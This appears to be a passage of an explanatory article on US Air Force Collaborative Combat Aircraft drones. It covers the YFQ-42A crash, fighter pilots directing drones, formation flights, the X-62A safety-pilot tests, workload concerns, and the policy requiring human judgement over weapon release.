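The Air Force has published timelines of many Reaper crashes that are precise to the second, but the public has little more than one sentence about the cause of the YFQ-42A crash. General Atomics and the Air Force have not disclosed how high the aircraft climbed, how long it flew, or what the crew on the ground saw. They also have not said whether a warning appeared, whether anyone tried to intervene, or whether the crew had a backup flight mode or a way to end the flight.

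It is also unclear whether mission software was running on the April flight. In February, a YFQ-42A had flown for more than four hours with Collins Aerospace's software under a ground operator's control (Military Times, 2026), but the April flight may have used the autopilot alone. The company has not said whether the software mishandled correct data or started from a wrong figure that somebody had entered. A software fix suits the first explanation better, although a new check on entered figures would also be a software change.

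A pilot on board the YFQ-42A would probably have felt the aircraft respond wrongly, but would have had to correct it through flight software, as the Qantas captain did in 2008. If the aircraft went out of control within a few seconds, the pilot might only have had time to eject. If it drifted slowly and had a simpler backup mode, a pilot could have saved it, and perhaps a remote crew could have too.

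The correction reached the other YFQ-42As, since General Atomics had already built several, much as Airbus's redesign reached other A330s after Flight 72.

### An F-22 pilot directs a drone

In early October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. The pilot gave the drone "high-level tactical directives", and its software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, according to the Air Force announcement quoted in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). Crewed fighters had flown beside both types of drone that summer without controlling them.

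The announcement's description of the pilot's role does not make clear who could have overridden the drone in October. On the YFQ-44A's first flight, an operator supervised from the ground, and the aircraft could return to land at the push of a button. In October, someone on the ground probably still supervised the drone while the F-22 pilot gave it tasks. If so, the test divided oversight between two people, and its safety depended on their agreeing who would act if the drone misbehaved.

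The F-22 has one seat, so its pilot has no crewmate to watch the drone. Earlier trials with the MQ-20, an older General Atomics jet drone, suggest how the pilot might control a drone while flying. In a 2025 trial, the pilot controlled the MQ-20 with a tablet, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. In a later trial, the pilot could change the drone's waypoints, send it on patrol or order a set manoeuvre (General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20*).

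Giving orders like these takes little of the pilot's time because the software does the detailed flying. Noticing that the software has carried out an order wrongly takes more time, because the pilot has to look away from the fighter's own instruments, remember what the drone was supposed to be doing and compare that with what it is doing. The Air Force has released no workload measurements from the October test, and a planned demonstration with one drone could not show how a pilot would cope with several during an emergency in the fighter.

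### Several drones flying together

*Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) first flew in formation on 26 October and that news of the flight came on 10 November. Shield AI's mission software flew several CCAs together and carried out simulated air combat manoeuvres, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

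According to the published summaries, the software flew the drones. The summaries do not identify who held safety control, or specify whether one person supervised the whole group or each drone had its own operator. An operator with one drone can abandon a manoeuvre as soon as the drone drifts, but an operator with several must first identify which one has drifted and check that moving it will not put it in another's path.

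Formation flying leaves an operator little time to intervene. If two jets 100 metres apart drift together at 20 metres per second, they collide in five seconds. The software has to keep them apart, and an operator can realistically only stop the exercise before the gap becomes dangerous. The operators in the October test were probably on the ground, with no aircraft of their own to fly. If so, the test provides little evidence about whether a fighter pilot could supervise the same group while flying.

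### The X-62A and its safety pilots

The Air Force had already tested software that learned to fly from data, but with people on board. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft or be flown by experimental software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it to test software trained by machine learning, much of it through trial and error in simulated dogfights. Shield AI was one of the suppliers.

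The X-62A made 21 test flights in this programme between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within about 2,000 feet of each other.

DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to switch off the software during the dogfights. This is a good result, but DARPA's statement does not include the number of takeovers on the other flights, where engineers were still learning how the software behaved outside a simulator.

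The testers wanted pilots on board because nobody can check learned behaviour by reading a list of rules. Software that performs well in a simulator may respond differently to real air, sensors and delays. The teams also made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the programme. With a safety pilot ready to disconnect the software, they could fly a new version without first proving it safe in every situation. The pilots could also protect the people in the other F-16 by enforcing the safety rules of mock combat, such as the minimum distance between aircraft.

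The safety pilots were well placed to take over. They were test pilots who knew when each exercise would begin, felt the aircraft's motion and had the controls within reach. They were also not returning to the task after hours of boredom, which Bainbridge thought was the most difficult situation.

The learned software flew the X-62A without a crash, while conventional software crashed the YFQ-42A, but this does not show that learned software is safer, because the aircraft differed in what they could fall back on. If a safety pilot disconnected the experimental software, or the X-62A exceeded set limits, control returned to the F-16's ordinary flight controls, which had been in service for decades. On the YFQ-42A, the new software was the flight control system. The Air Force could give a CCA a simple, well-tested backup without adding a cockpit, but the backup would have to take over automatically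 if the main software failed near the ground.

### The case for leaving out the cockpit

The Air Force wants more combat aircraft than it can afford to buy and crew as conventional fighters. It argues that collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) will enlarge the fleet at lower cost and extend the "reach, awareness and survivability" of the crewed jets they accompany. Leaving out the cockpit also saves the weight of a seat, canopy and oxygen supply, and a commander can risk a CCA without risking a pilot's life.

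Test crashes are easier to accept for the same reason. In an Air Force statement reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the service's fighter programmes, defended "failing forward". He said the programme had found a risk, learned from the data and continued. The Air Force would rather take such risks in testing than in combat. The April crash partly supports this argument because it hurt nobody and exposed a fault before the aircraft entered service.

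However, builders may also be tempted to fly an uncrewed test aircraft before they have checked it enough. "The customer says move quick, and we're moving quick," Alexander told Trimble. Johnson and Shea had suggested after the Nogales crash that people tolerate more technical risk when nobody is on board. General Atomics might well have tested the new autopilot longer if the aircraft had carried a pilot. Whether that would have been better depends on the consequences of the delay and on whether more simulation would have found the fault.

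The saving in lives is also limited, because people can still be under the flight path or in the fighter alongside. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports Marine Corps concerns that wingman drones could hit the crewed aircraft they accompany.

Workload is the most immediate objection, and some of the people raising it work on the programme. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the systems are connected. The Air Force has not settled how many CCAs one person will direct. Trevithick cites past proposals of three to eight for each crewed fighter. In simulations, people supervising four aircraft often failed to notice problems, even though they did not also have to fly a jet.

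Cropsey wants controls as easy to use as a phone's, with the complexity hidden. That should make orders quicker to give, but it may make faults harder to recognise. A fighter pilot may need to know only that a drone has stopped responding, while someone diagnosing the problem needs to know whether its engine, radio or software has failed. The Air Force could send those details to a second person on the ground, but that would require more staff and a dependable link, which reduces the advantage of having a fighter pilot direct the drones from nearby.

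Cropsey also wants people to make their mistakes in simulators before trying the same operations in the air. For CCAs, this would replace some of what the X-62A's safety pilots provided. But it can reveal only the failures that somebody thinks to simulate, or that occur by chance because the simulator is accurate enough to produce them.

### Human judgement over weapons

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. It permits autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, but many of these need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

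The U.S. Air Force has made a stricter promise for CCAs. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, issued after a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in 2026, states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon.

In the same announcement, General Dale White says a CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person chooses the target and approves the shot, and the software then performs the technical steps. They would be harder to reconcile if a pilot could approve an attack on anything of a certain type in a large area over the next half hour. The announcement does not specify how broad the parameters may be.

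Human Rights Watch and other groups that campaign against autonomous weapons want binding international rules that guarantee meaningful human control. They argue that software cannot weigh the value of a human life, and that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for an unlawful attack. They also object that the directive's word "appropriate" lets the military decide how much human judgement to require. Defenders of the directive reply that different weapons need different kinds of control, since a person may be too slow to approve each shot at an incoming missile. The disagreement over CCAs is narrower, because the Air Force has promised that a person will decide whether to attack. It is still unclear how much that person will know about the target and how long they will have to check it.

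The Air Force also says the operator keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times", which no radio link can guarantee. The original 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft not to select new targets if they lost contact with their operators. A target that someone approved before the link failed is harder to handle, because the operator can no longer cancel the attack if civilians arrive or the identification proves wrong. The designers have to decide in advance how long an approval lasts.
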